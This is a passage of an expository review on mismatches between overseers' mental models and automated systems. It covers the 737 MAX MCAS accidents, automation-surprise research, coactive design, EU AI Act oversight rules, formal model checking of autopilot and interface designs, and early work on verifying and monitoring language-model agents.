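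### The Boeing 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and regulators worldwide grounded the fleet. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, a study led from NASA's Ames Research Center, Barshi, Degani and colleagues show how one part of the design could make a fully predictable machine look unpredictable to its pilots.

The part in question controls the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Tilting it, which pilots call trimming, raises or lowers the aircraft's nose. An electric motor tilts the stabilizer on command from thumb switches on the pilots' controls or from the flight control computer. Three functions in the computer can command the motor: the autopilot, the speed trim system, and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of 737s.

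If one of these functions fails and keeps trimming, it can force the aircraft into a dive or a stall. A switch under the cockpit floor protects against this "runaway trim" by stopping the motor when the pilot moves the control column in the opposite direction to the trim. But MCAS had to be able to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so the design disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active.

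Pulling back on the column stopped the trim motor if the autopilot was trimming the nose down, but not if MCAS was. The rule was fixed, but the result depended on which function was giving the command, and a pilot might have no way to tell. To the pilot, the same action in what looked like the same situation sometimes worked and sometimes did not, which Barshi and colleagues call apparent non-determinism.

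On the first of the two flights, Lion Air 610, the confusion began before MCAS did anything. A sensor on the left side was giving wrong readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an imminent stall, and kept shaking. Other alerts then showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about altitude and airspeed. On the 737, the crew must work out which side is correct. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they completed it.

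The pilots then raised the wing flaps, a normal step after takeoff. This armed MCAS, which the crew did not know about, and it began to trim the nose down in response to the faulty sensor's readings. The captain had the flaps lowered again, which would have kept MCAS off if they had stayed down. They came back up, and the published cockpit transcript does not explain why. From then on, the captain used his thumb switch to reverse the trim each time MCAS activated, and he kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations. But he never mentioned the trimming to the first officer, and may not have been fully aware of it himself. When he handed over control, the first officer did not use the thumb switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

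The disabled switch was one cause among several. MCAS relied on a faulty sensor, the crew didn't know about MCAS, and the constant stall warning probably made it harder for them to think. The two pilots also never reached a shared understanding of the captain's remedy. Telling them about MCAS might not have been enough, since the crew of the second flight to crash, Ethiopian Airlines 302, supposedly knew about it and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it.

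Barshi and colleagues recommend that, before anyone flies the machine, designers write out how it behaves and compare this with what the user will believe. Model checking, in which software explores every state of a design, can automate part of that work. Barshi and colleagues made their own comparison after the accidents, when they already knew where to look, so it shows that the method can expose a conflict between behavior and belief, but not how reliably designers would find one among the many details of a new aircraft.

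### Is a wrong mental model the right explanation?

Another tradition explains surprises by the pilot's attention rather than by a mismatch between the pilot's model and the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that people come to trust reliable automation too much and stop checking it properly, a problem known as complacency. In 2016, Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed a "sensemaking" account, in which pilots are always trying to fit what they see to their current understanding of the situation. In this account, pilots are surprised when the fit fails, and they then have to build a new understanding, often from ambiguous information.

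De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared these two accounts using answers from a survey of 200 Dutch pilots, the same one that de Boer and Hurts analyzed. They tested three predictions:

- If complacency is the problem, a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust in the automation. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% reported no change in trust, and only 9% reported a large drop.
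- If complacency is the problem, an alert or a colleague should often be what reveals the mismatch. In fact, 89% of pilots said they had noticed it themselves.
- If complacency is the problem, pilots should blame excessive trust or poor situation awareness, whereas the sensemaking account predicts that they will blame a lack of knowledge about the system. The most common answer was neither. Pilots named a system malfunction in 63% of cases.

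De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking account fitted better on all three points, but the third result supports it only weakly. They counted "system malfunction" as a lack of understanding because real faults are rare in certified aircraft. That may often be right, but it treats a pilot's claim that the machine was broken as evidence that the pilot misunderstood it. They also compared 12% for excessive trust with 19% for lack of knowledge, although the two percentages seem to have different bases. The 12% is a share of the 315 reasons that pilots gave, but the 19% appears to be a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, excessive trust comes to 21% (38 out of 180), slightly more than lack of knowledge.

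The second result also has a problem. The survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it left out potential surprises that went unnoticed. Complacency would do the most harm in those cases. The finding about trust holds up better, although De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that it depends on pilots' own reports.

Even if the sensemaking account is right, it does not rule out a mismatch. De Boer and Dekker themselves think faulty mental models lie behind many of the "malfunctions". The account adds attention to how people revise a model under pressure. The conflict over the column switch existed on paper before Lion Air 610 took off, but the crew had to interpret it in minutes, with the column shaking and the instruments giving conflicting readings.

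The explanations lead to different advice. Parasuraman and Manzey want to make people more resistant to complacency. Rankin and colleagues would have crews practice with ambiguous and conflicting information to prepare them for the unexpected. Sarter and Woods would give the automation fewer, simpler modes and clearer feedback about what it will do next. They would also keep training pilots throughout their careers, because the situations that expose gaps in their knowledge are rare. The FAA's working group recommended better training and procedures in the near term and simpler modes in future designs.

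Recent warnings outside the airlines have focused on the pilot. In October 2026, a speaker at a business aviation safety event said that pilots must know when automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*. In November, a US safety committee for general aviation, which includes most private flying, warned that an autopilot can hide a developing problem, as Walsh reported in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (2026). For example, it may hold the aircraft's heading and altitude while ice builds up or the fuel becomes unbalanced. The committee advised pilots to learn their system's limits, practice flying by hand and know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly. But knowing how to disconnect it helps only if the pilot suspects a problem, and a pilot who sees a steady heading and altitude has little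 reason to suspect one.

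## Specifying what each side must represent

The crew of Lion Air 610 had to fight a function that they did not know existed. But nobody can teach an overseer everything about a complex machine, so designers have to decide beforehand what the overseer needs to know. It helps to start from decisions rather than facts:

1. List the decisions in which the right choice for one party depends on what the other is doing, knows or can do.
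2. For each decision, write down what the person must know to make it, and how soon.
3. Separately, write down what the system must represent to do its part.
4. Work out what would happen if the two pictures disagreed.

The designer can leave out anything that affects none of these decisions. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, give the example of a firefighter, who does not need to know the details of the injuries an ambulance crew is treating. A firefighter about to cut open a car does need to know whether the crew is ready to move the patient.

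### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed a similar approach into a method for designing robots that work with people. They distinguish "hard" dependencies, such as a robot's need for help with an object too heavy for it to lift, from "soft" ones, where the parties could manage separately but do better together, as when one warns the other to watch their step.

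The designer breaks the task into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each requires. For every way of dividing the work, the designer gives one color to the party performing the subtask and another to the party supporting it.

| Color | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
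| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Unless the supporter is rated red, the two could work together on that subtask. The designer picks the combinations worth supporting and works out how much observability, predictability and directability each requires. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the team, task and surroundings. Predictability and directability mean much the same as in Gary Klein and colleagues' conditions for joint activity. Directability here includes both commands and subtle influences, such as a warning.

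Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could help only if the robot asked before going on (predictability), the person could see the obstacle (observability), and the answer changed what the robot did (directability). Fong used a handheld computer that showed the person a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

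The aim is enough of each property, not as much as possible, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Their team came first out of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The teams differed in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works, but two details of the winning design are instructive.

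The robot could not recognize a hose it had to pick up, so the operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot kept this model up to date using its own estimates. When those estimates were off, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one in the sensor data, and the operator dragged it back, making 34 such corrections in five runs. Few overseers can see a machine's representation this directly or correct it this easily.

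The team also tried to automate the grasp by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. This kept failing because the robot could not check its grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to. The team then let the operator preview each movement and change, repeat or skip it.

### Two directions

The procedure asks about the person and the system separately because a design can get one right and the other wrong.

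Suppose a driver knows exactly what their automated car can do, including that it may ask for help at roadworks. The request comes while the driver is reaching for a bottle on the back seat. Knowing the car better would not help at that moment. The car would have to detect that the driver was not ready, and slow down or give more warning.

Now suppose the car has a camera and an accurate model of the driver's attention, which shows that the driver is watching the road. If the driver wrongly believes that the car can detect a stopped truck, the driver may brake too late even while watching the car approach one.

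*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) treats this two-way relationship as a reason to study such teams separately from all-human teams. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that designers must validate a system's assumptions about people, including implicit ones. Some systems infer a driver's intentions from behavior, but even a fixed two-second warning rests on assumptions that designers need to check against real drivers.

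The table applies the procedure to four decisions in the car. Control authority means being in charge of the driving at that moment.

| Decision | What the driver must know | What the car must represent | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes now? | Who currently has control authority | The same, and whether the driver has noticed the latest change | Both can observe who has control, and the car keeps it until the driver has taken over |
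| When should the driver take over? | What the car cannot handle, and how much warning it gives | How long the driver needs, and whether the driver is watching the road | The driver can predict requests, and the car makes them early enough |
| Overtake one vehicle or two? | Where the car plans to pull back in | Where the driver wants to pull back in | The driver can see the plan and change it |
| Should the driver brake for a pedestrian? | Whether the car has detected the pedestrian and will brake | Whether the driver is already braking | The driver can see what the car has detected in time to act |

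The car needs more than an accurate record of who has control, because the driver may not have noticed a handover. To detect this, the car must also represent who the driver believes has control. Jonker and colleagues allow for such nested models, in which one agent's model of a teammate includes the teammate's beliefs about the team. The car in the original scenario does not monitor its driver, so it cannot meet the requirements for the first two decisions, however well the manufacturer trains drivers.

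### A definition that designers can test

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011), in *Shared mental models*, defined sharing by means of questions. The designer chooses a set of questions, Q, that capture what the model is for. As Jonker and colleagues restate the definition, a group shares a model M to the extent θ if each member has a model M<sub>A</sub> that meets two conditions:

- subject overlap(M, M<sub>A</sub>, Q) = 1, so the member's model covers every subject that the questions raise;
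- agreement(M, M<sub>A</sub>, Q) ≥ θ, so the member's model gives the same answers as M at least to the extent θ.

Requiring the same answers is too strict for a person and a machine. If the question is how much room there is ahead, the driver's answer may be "plenty" and the car's 42 meters. These answers are compatible if each side can act on its own without getting in the other's way or relying on something that the other will not do. For an overseer and an AI system, a more useful measure is therefore:

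compatibility = (questions in Q to which the two models give compatible answers) ÷ (all questions in Q)

A question that either side cannot answer lowers the score. The machine's answers can come from its code, its logs or its behavior in a test. Testers also need the true answers, because even perfectly compatible models can both be wrong.

A single score can hide a dangerous mismatch. Suppose a driver and car are scored on ten questions and give compatible answers to all of them except who has control. They score 0.9. Another driver and car disagree only about the arrival time, the route and the next charging stop. They score 0.7 but are much safer, because they agree on who has control.

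Jonker and colleagues account for differences in importance by dividing the model into components and adding up their weighted scores. The weights sum to 1 and depend on the situation. In their pilot experiment, teams of three software agents fetched colored blocks in a set order from nine rooms. One team did not communicate, one shared what its members had found, one shared what they intended to do, and one shared both.

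The team that shared both kinds of information was fastest. Sharing only one kind was also better than sharing nothing when the order repeated some colors, but it did not help when all six colors were different.

A weighted sum fits that last result poorly, because a team earns credit for each component separately. Jonker and colleagues accept that the right way to combine components may depend on the situation. Their experiment was small and involved no people, but the problem also applies to the car. Making some questions pass-or-fail would be safer, because a driver and car that disagree about who has control would then fail the test whatever else they agree on.

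### Who chooses the questions?

The choice of questions can greatly change how well the two sides score on agreement. An employer and a hiring system will agree perfectly if they are asked only what the pass mark is and which candidates reached it, but they may not if they are also asked whether a capable but quiet candidate would pass. Whoever writes the questions decides which misunderstandings count, and therefore whose interests the test protects. An employer might ask only about cost and speed, while applicants would probably want to know whether an accent or a disability lowers a candidate's score.

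In *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork*, Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk separate the questions of how much knowledge a team should share, what knowledge, and among whom. They argue that the answers depend partly on what the team values, such as robustness, efficiency or information security. A team that often loses members may want several people to know each critical fact. If members risk capture and interrogation, it may be better for most of them to know little.

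Harbers and colleagues would leave these choices to domain experts. That is reasonable for technical questions but risky in hiring, where the experts may be the managers whose evaluations trained the system. Those managers would have little reason to ask whether their evaluations were fair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest interviews and workshops to find out which moral reasons matter to the people involved, and designers could use the same meetings to collect questions.

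Even a well-meaning group will miss some of what each side must represent. As *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out, researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. A questionnaire about the 737 MAX would have exposed the problem with the column switch only if someone had thought to ask whether pulling back on the column always stops the trim motor. Questions can also change the mental model they are meant to measure. For example, asking operators how trustworthy an AI system is may make them more skeptical of it.

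### How much detail is enough?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask whether a car needs to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also the person's height, age, goals and intentions. They leave the answer to each system's designers. A useful rule is that a detail matters if a different value would change what the car or the driver should do.

By that rule, whether the car must represent pedestrians' ages depends on how it drives. If it slows to walking pace near anyone at the curb, it can ignore age. If it keeps its speed because adults usually wait, it has to tell adults from children, who may run out. It can get that judgment wrong, so a simpler representation with more cautious driving may be safer. Ignoring age also intrudes less on pedestrians, who never chose to deal with the car.

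People also simplify their models of systems. The 2022 review repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people pressing the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than necessary. Their model of the calculator is wrong, but the error does almost no harm. The review also cites Rasmussen's work suggesting that people keep several models of a system, at different levels of detail, and use one with just enough information for the task. A driver may only need to know that the car cannot cope with heavy rain, while a mechanic needs to know why.

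### When the same word means different things

Sometimes the parties seem to agree because they use the same word. In the hiring scenario, "competence" includes teamwork. The employer may take teamwork to mean helping colleagues meet a deadline, while an applicant may think of years spent covering for absent coworkers. The system measures whatever combination of facial expressions, words and tone was associated with good evaluations of current employees. The employer and the applicant could both accept a teamwork score of 8 out of 10 and both misunderstand what the system had measured.

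Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider it critical that job seekers, employers and the AI system use the same meaning of competence for the particular job. One way to start is to replace the word "competence" with something people can observe, such as "tells colleagues about a delay before they ask". The employer and applicants can then argue about whether the job requires this, and testers can check whether people who do it get higher scores. If those people don't score higher, the system is measuring something else, and a better explanation of the score will not fix that.

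The parties may never fully agree, and they don't always have to. Lindley and colleagues cite research showing that people can cooperate around a shared object while interpreting it differently, and argue that collaborators can even disagree as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. But that standard suits collaborators better than job applicants, who never see their scores and have no chance to negotiate. An employer may understand exactly how the system's representation of teamwork differs from an applicant's and still reject the applicant because of that difference.

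### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. Overseers must receive the system in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
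- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a stop.

These abilities fit coactive design fairly well, since overseers need to observe, predict and direct the system. But nothing in the list explicitly requires the system to represent the overseer's attention, workload or beliefs. A regulator could perhaps argue that nobody can effectively oversee a car that hands control to a distracted driver, but that would be an interpretation of the general requirement.

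The list also sets no test of whether overseers understand the system. It requires them to understand the "relevant" capacities and limitations but does not specify which ones are relevant. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, will make much of that choice because it must identify the oversight measures before putting the system on the market.

Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations. According to its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight made compliance harder than expected.

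The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they may narrow its scope. Where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, for some products. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. Article 14 does not apply directly to motor vehicles, which come under separate laws listed in Section B of Annex I.

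The European Union also relaxed a broader duty on training. Providers and deployers (the organizations that use AI systems) previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could meet this duty even if its recruiters misread the candidates' scores. From December 2027, however, the provider will have to supply the hiring system in a form that enables its overseers to interpret those scores correctly.

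## Checking formally whether an interface gives an adequate model of a machine

If engineers know all the rules that a machine follows, a computer can compare the machine with the user's picture of it in every situation the two can reach, including those that nobody thought to ask about. Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, worked out a way to do this. It needs four descriptions:

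- The machine model lists the machine's states and the events that move it from one state to another.
- The task sorts those states into classes that the user has to tell apart, such as legal and illegal ones.
- The interface determines which events the user can see.
- The user-model is the simplified description of the machine that its user works from. Analysts can take it from the manual or the training material.

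The method checks what information an interface gives users but not how that information looks, so a display could pass the check and still be too small to read.

### Running the two models in step

The analyst starts both models in their initial states and follows every event that can happen. An event's effect on the user-model depends on how the interface treats it:

- An observed event has its own indication, so both models move.
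- A masked event shares an indication with others, as when one warning light comes on for any of three faults. Both models move, but the user learns only that something in the group has happened.
- An unobserved event has no indication. The machine changes state and the user-model stays where it is.

At each point, the analyst pairs the machine's actual state with the state the user-model gives. The analyst rejects the design if any reachable pair is an error state or a blocking state. In an error state, the two states belong to different classes, so the user thinks the machine is in a safe state when it is not, or the reverse. In a blocking state, something visible can happen that the user-model rules out.

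Degani and Heymann demonstrate this on an abstract machine with five states, numbered 1 to 5, and a user-model with three, A to C. Events are named with Greek letters, and one of them, μ, is unobserved. Of the 15 pairs of machine state and user-model state, 11 can occur. Three δ events in a row bring the machine to state 1 and the user-model to B, both of which are legal. If α happens next, the machine enters state 4, which is illegal, but the user-model stays in B. The user has followed every indication correctly but is now wrong about whether the machine is safe. The design also has a blocking state, in which the machine can make a β transition that the user-model does not contain.

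Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, use a more familiar machine, a simplified vehicle transmission, to show how to correct a faulty user-model. The transmission has three speeds (low, medium and high), which the driver changes with a lever. Within each speed, it also shifts automatically between torque levels: L1, L2 and L3 in low, M1 and M2 in medium, and H1, H2 and H3 in high. The driver needs to know only which speed the transmission is in and which it will enter next. But pushing the lever up moves the transmission from L1 or L2 to medium, and from L3 to high.

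If the display shows only the speed, a driver in low cannot predict what the lever will do. (The control column of the 737 MAX posed a similar problem.)

An alternative display divides low into two parts. Low-1 means that pushing the lever up leads to medium, and Low-2 means that it leads to high. The display changes from Low-1 to Low-2 when the transmission shifts up automatically. It fails after two events. First, the transmission shifts automatically from L1 to L2, and the display changes to Low-2. The driver then pushes the lever up, expecting high, but gets medium, which produces the error state (M1, High).

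The corrected user-model has five states, with separate states for L1, L2 and L3 but only one for medium and one for high. After the same two events, the machine is in M1 and the user-model is correctly in medium. Heymann and Degani checked every other reachable pair of machine and user-model states and found no error or blocking states.

### Generating the smallest adequate interface

Designers could keep guessing at user-models and checking them, but Heymann and Degani found a way to derive one from the machine. Their procedure looks for pairs of machine states that the user must be able to tell apart:

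1. Mark every pair whose two states belong to different classes.
2. Mark any other pair if a single event can lead from its two states to a pair that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The user can safely treat the states in an unmarked pair as the same. The transmission has 28 pairs of states, and step 1 marks the 21 that combine different speeds. Step 2 marks the pairs L1/L3 and L2/L3, because moving the lever from L3 leads to a different speed than moving it from L1 or L2.

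The procedure also marks the pair L1 and L2. The lever leads from both to medium, but an automatic upshift takes L1 to L2 and L2 to L3, and the lever leads from L2 and L3 to different speeds. Only four pairs remain unmarked, all within medium or within high, and merging the states in these pairs gives the five-state user-model.

The procedure then simplifies the events. An event needs no indication if it never changes the state of the reduced model, and events that always have the same effect can share an indication. In another of Heymann and Degani's examples, the method reduced a machine with 9 states and 25 transitions to a user-model with 5 states and 16 transitions.

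The resulting user-model is correct and cannot be reduced further, but it is not necessarily easy to learn. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that the reduced models are not always intuitive. The method may group states that share no obvious feature, and it may put one machine state in two groups. It sometimes produces several equally valid user-models, so designers have to choose between them on other grounds.

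### Altitude capture

Degani and Heymann also applied their check to part of a real autopilot. They built the machine model from extensive tests in a flight simulator and took the user-model from the aircraft's manual.

When the aircraft gets close to its target altitude, this autopilot enters a capture mode that levels it off. If the pilot selects a new altitude during the capture, the autopilot may change to a mode with no altitude limit. This depends on whether the new altitude is ahead of or behind the altitude where the capture began. The manual incorrectly gave the aircraft's current altitude as the reference point, so a pilot who chose an altitude between the two would get a result that the manual did not predict.

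An incident report shows how hazardous the mode without a limit can be. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet had just passed 26,500 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer entered the new altitude during the capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute, too slowly for the pilots to notice. They found out at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude. The new altitude was behind the aircraft by either rule, so the error in the manual does not explain this incident. The crew may not have known or remembered the rule at all.

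*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyzes a related problem in the autopilot of another airliner, the MD-88. The problem appeared in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. Entering the new altitude armed the capture function. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began the capture and, as it normally does, disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to make the aircraft climb faster. This ended the capture, and with the function disarmed, the autopilot was no longer set to stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

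As the aircraft passed through its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened. The function had armed but was no longer armed, and the only sign of the change was a blank where the display had shown "ALT".

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, reduced the autopilot to two variables, the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold) and whether capture is armed. A third variable represents the pilot's model, in which capture is either on or off. In this model, capture comes on when the pilot arms it and stays on as the aircraft approaches the target altitude, until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot disarms capture.

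The real autopilot will level the aircraft off if capture is armed or if the pitch mode is already altitude capture. The pilot's model is therefore right as long as this condition is true:

capture is on in the pilot's model = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is altitude capture)

Rushby made this an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. The table shows how it fails.

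| Event | Pitch mode | Is capture armed? | Is capture on in the pilot's model? | Does the invariant hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The automatic mode change in the third event does no harm by itself, because the aircraft would still level off. But after the change, an ordinary adjustment has an unexpected effect.

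Rushby found this sequence with Murφ, a program developed at Stanford that searches all the states a system can reach. It applies every rule that describes an event to the initial state, then to each new state that results, and tests the invariant as it goes. The three variables have only 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations, so the search soon either runs out of new states or reaches one that breaks the invariant. If it reaches one, Murφ prints the events that led there. It found the captain's mistake in 0.24 seconds on a computer from around 2000.

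Rushby already knew about the incident, so finding it again proves little. The attempts to repair the design are more informative. Leveson and Palmer had earlier found the same problem by examining a formal description by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot switched to altitude hold, but warned that this might interfere with other goals of the design. When Rushby made the change, Murφ found a new surprise, in which a pilot who selected altitude hold during the climb would disarm capture without realizing it.

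Rushby corrected that mismatch, and Murφ found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button again after the capture had begun, capture would be off in the pilot's model, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during a capture. Murφ then checked all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

The same method can represent a forgetful pilot. Rushby added a rule that can at any moment reverse the pilot's belief about whether capture is armed, and a light that shows whether it is. If the pilot checks the light before every action, no action has a surprising result. But real pilots will not always check, and the captain in the simulator had a tenth of a second to notice a change.

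Rushby does not claim that this small model matches the real MD-88 autopilot. The argument for the method is that it checks every sequence the model allows. Test pilots behave more like real users than a three-variable model does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. According to Rushby, experience with computer hardware and communication protocols suggests that searching a simplified model completely usually finds more faults than testing part of the real system. Rushby recommends using such searches alongside experiments with people.

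### Full control

A user can know which class of state a machine is in and still be wrong about which commands it will accept. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, define a property, full control, that covers this problem. They distinguish commands, which the user gives; observations, which are visible actions the machine takes by itself; and internal actions, which the user cannot see.

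Suppose that some sequence of commands and observations has brought the system to state s<sub>S</sub> and the user's mental model to state s<sub>H</sub>. Let A<sub>c</sub> be the set of commands that are possible in a state, and A<sub>o</sub> the set of possible observations. The mental model allows full control if, after every sequence that both can follow:

A<sub>c</sub>(s<sub>S</sub>) = A<sub>c</sub>(s<sub>H</sub>) and A<sub>o</sub>(s<sub>S</sub>) ⊆ A<sub>o</sub>(s<sub>H</sub>)

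The user must know exactly which commands are available and must expect everything the system might visibly do. It does no harm if the user also expects some things that never happen.

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, includes a telephone example that shows why commands have to match. A caller who is worried about a friend puts the friend on hold and calls the emergency services. The caller then tries to put the emergency operator on hold to pass on the advice, but the telephone does not allow this for emergency calls. Bredereke found this problem with a related method. The telephone fails to do something that the caller's model allows but does nothing that the model rules out, so Degani and Heymann's test for blocking states would not catch the problem on its own.

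Combéfis and colleagues' software generates the smallest mental model that allows full control. If none exists, it gives a sequence of events that shows why. They tried it on a NASA model of the Boeing 777's autopilot, which was too large to analyze whole. One part had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, which the software reduced to a mental model with 25 states and 180 transitions. They found a potential mode confusion in the airspeed logic.

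Even after that reduction, 180 transitions are a lot to learn. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis point out in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* that a full-control model describes what a perfect operator would understand, but not how a person could learn it. They investigate how to teach such a model in parts.

### What the checks assume

All these methods need a user-model, which nobody observes directly. Rushby argues that this matters little for finding faults. If a design violates a plausible expectation, such as one that the training material encourages, designers should look at it whether or not any particular pilot has that expectation. It matters more when a design passes, because the check only rules out surprises for users who have exactly the assumed model. Real users may have a different one, so designers also have to test what users believe.

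Bolton and colleagues cite Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run", which makes them very unlike finite state machines. Some researchers have tried to make the assumed model more realistic. Javaux started with everything an operator needs to know and let the rarely used parts fade, as they might in memory. The resulting models led to mode confusion in an autopilot under rare conditions. But *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which concerns systems that combine people, computers and physical machinery, describes work combining formal methods with models of human cognition as still at an early stage.

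Analysts can avoid the problem by checking the interface alone. Campos and Harrison did this for a pump that delivers medicine into a patient's vein. They checked whether the top line of its screen showed one of three particular messages when, and only when, the pump was delivering medicine. The check failed because a nurse could press a function key that replaced the message while the medicine was still flowing. This kind of check needs no theory of what the nurse believes, but it cannot show that the nurse would be confused.

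Model size is another limit. Each new variable multiplies the number of possible states, so 10 on-off variables have 1,024 combinations and 30 have more than a billion. Even in 2002, programs like Murφ routinely searched tens of millions of states, and other techniques could handle far more. Analysts also simplify their models, as Rushby did by recording only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, but they may leave out a detail that matters. Bolton and colleagues warn that analysts using an invalid model can find problems that the real system does not have and miss ones that it does.

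### Learned controllers and AI agents

An AI agent based on a language model is much harder to check this way. Its next action can depend on everything in a long conversation, so there is no short list of states, and the same input can lead to different actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents' behavior, notes that standard deterministic checks assume fully known and predictable behavior. Random behavior calls for probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state. Degani and Heymann's method would then have to calculate how likely the user is to end up in an error state, and someone would have to decide what probability is acceptable.

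Researchers have recently found ways to build small models of such agents. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that does this for a language model acting in small simulated tasks, such as driving a taxi without running out of fuel or crossing a 4-by-4 grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. The tool describes a state to the language model, records the action it chooses and adds to the small model only the states that this action can lead to. A model checker called Storm then calculates the exact probability of, for example, running out of fuel.

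The results are exact only because the experiment is restricted. The language model has no memory of earlier steps, and the researchers fixed its random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same action. A different prompt would require a new analysis. The open models they tested generally did worse than controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning. The tool tests whether the controller is safe, not whether a person can predict it, though in principle an analyst could run a user-model in step with the model that the tool builds.

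In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) instead built machine models from records of what agents had done. They reduced each step to a type of action, such as "search" or "edit", and created one state for each type, with transitions showing which types followed which. For twelve public datasets, covering work such as fixing software and browsing the web, the models had only 7 to 43 states.

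These models are useful for monitoring, since features based on them predicted whether a task would fail with an AUROC of up to 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a set of customer-service tasks, one model fitted the action sequences of agents that used four different language models. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of actions more than the language model does. If so, an overseer's understanding of the usual sequence might still hold after the language model changes.

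Automata learned from observed runs are less suitable for finding surprises. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify the true automaton from observed runs alone, so a missing transition does not prove that the agent will never make it. Their method also drops most transitions that occur only once in the records, which makes sense for prediction, but those may be the ones an overseer does not expect. A state such as "edit" covers both correcting a typo and deleting a safety check, so it cannot separate legal states from illegal ones.

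None of this work checks an overseer's user-model against an AI agent, as Rushby checked a pilot's against an autopilot. The software around the agent may be a better place to start, because much of it follows fixed rules, which might determine which actions need approval, how long an approval lasts and what the "pause" button does. If an overseer believes that pausing stops everything, but commands the agent has already sent continue to run, that is an error state of the kind Degani and Heymann described. An analyst could find it without predicting what the language model will do.

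## Giving the AI system a model of its human overseers

Rushby's analysis of the MD-88 included a small model of the pilot, but the autopilot had none, so it could not react when the pilot's expectation became wrong. A system can also keep a model of the human while it runs. A car needs such a model to tell whether its driver has noticed a handover, and an AI agent that declines meetings on someone's behalf needs a model of that person.

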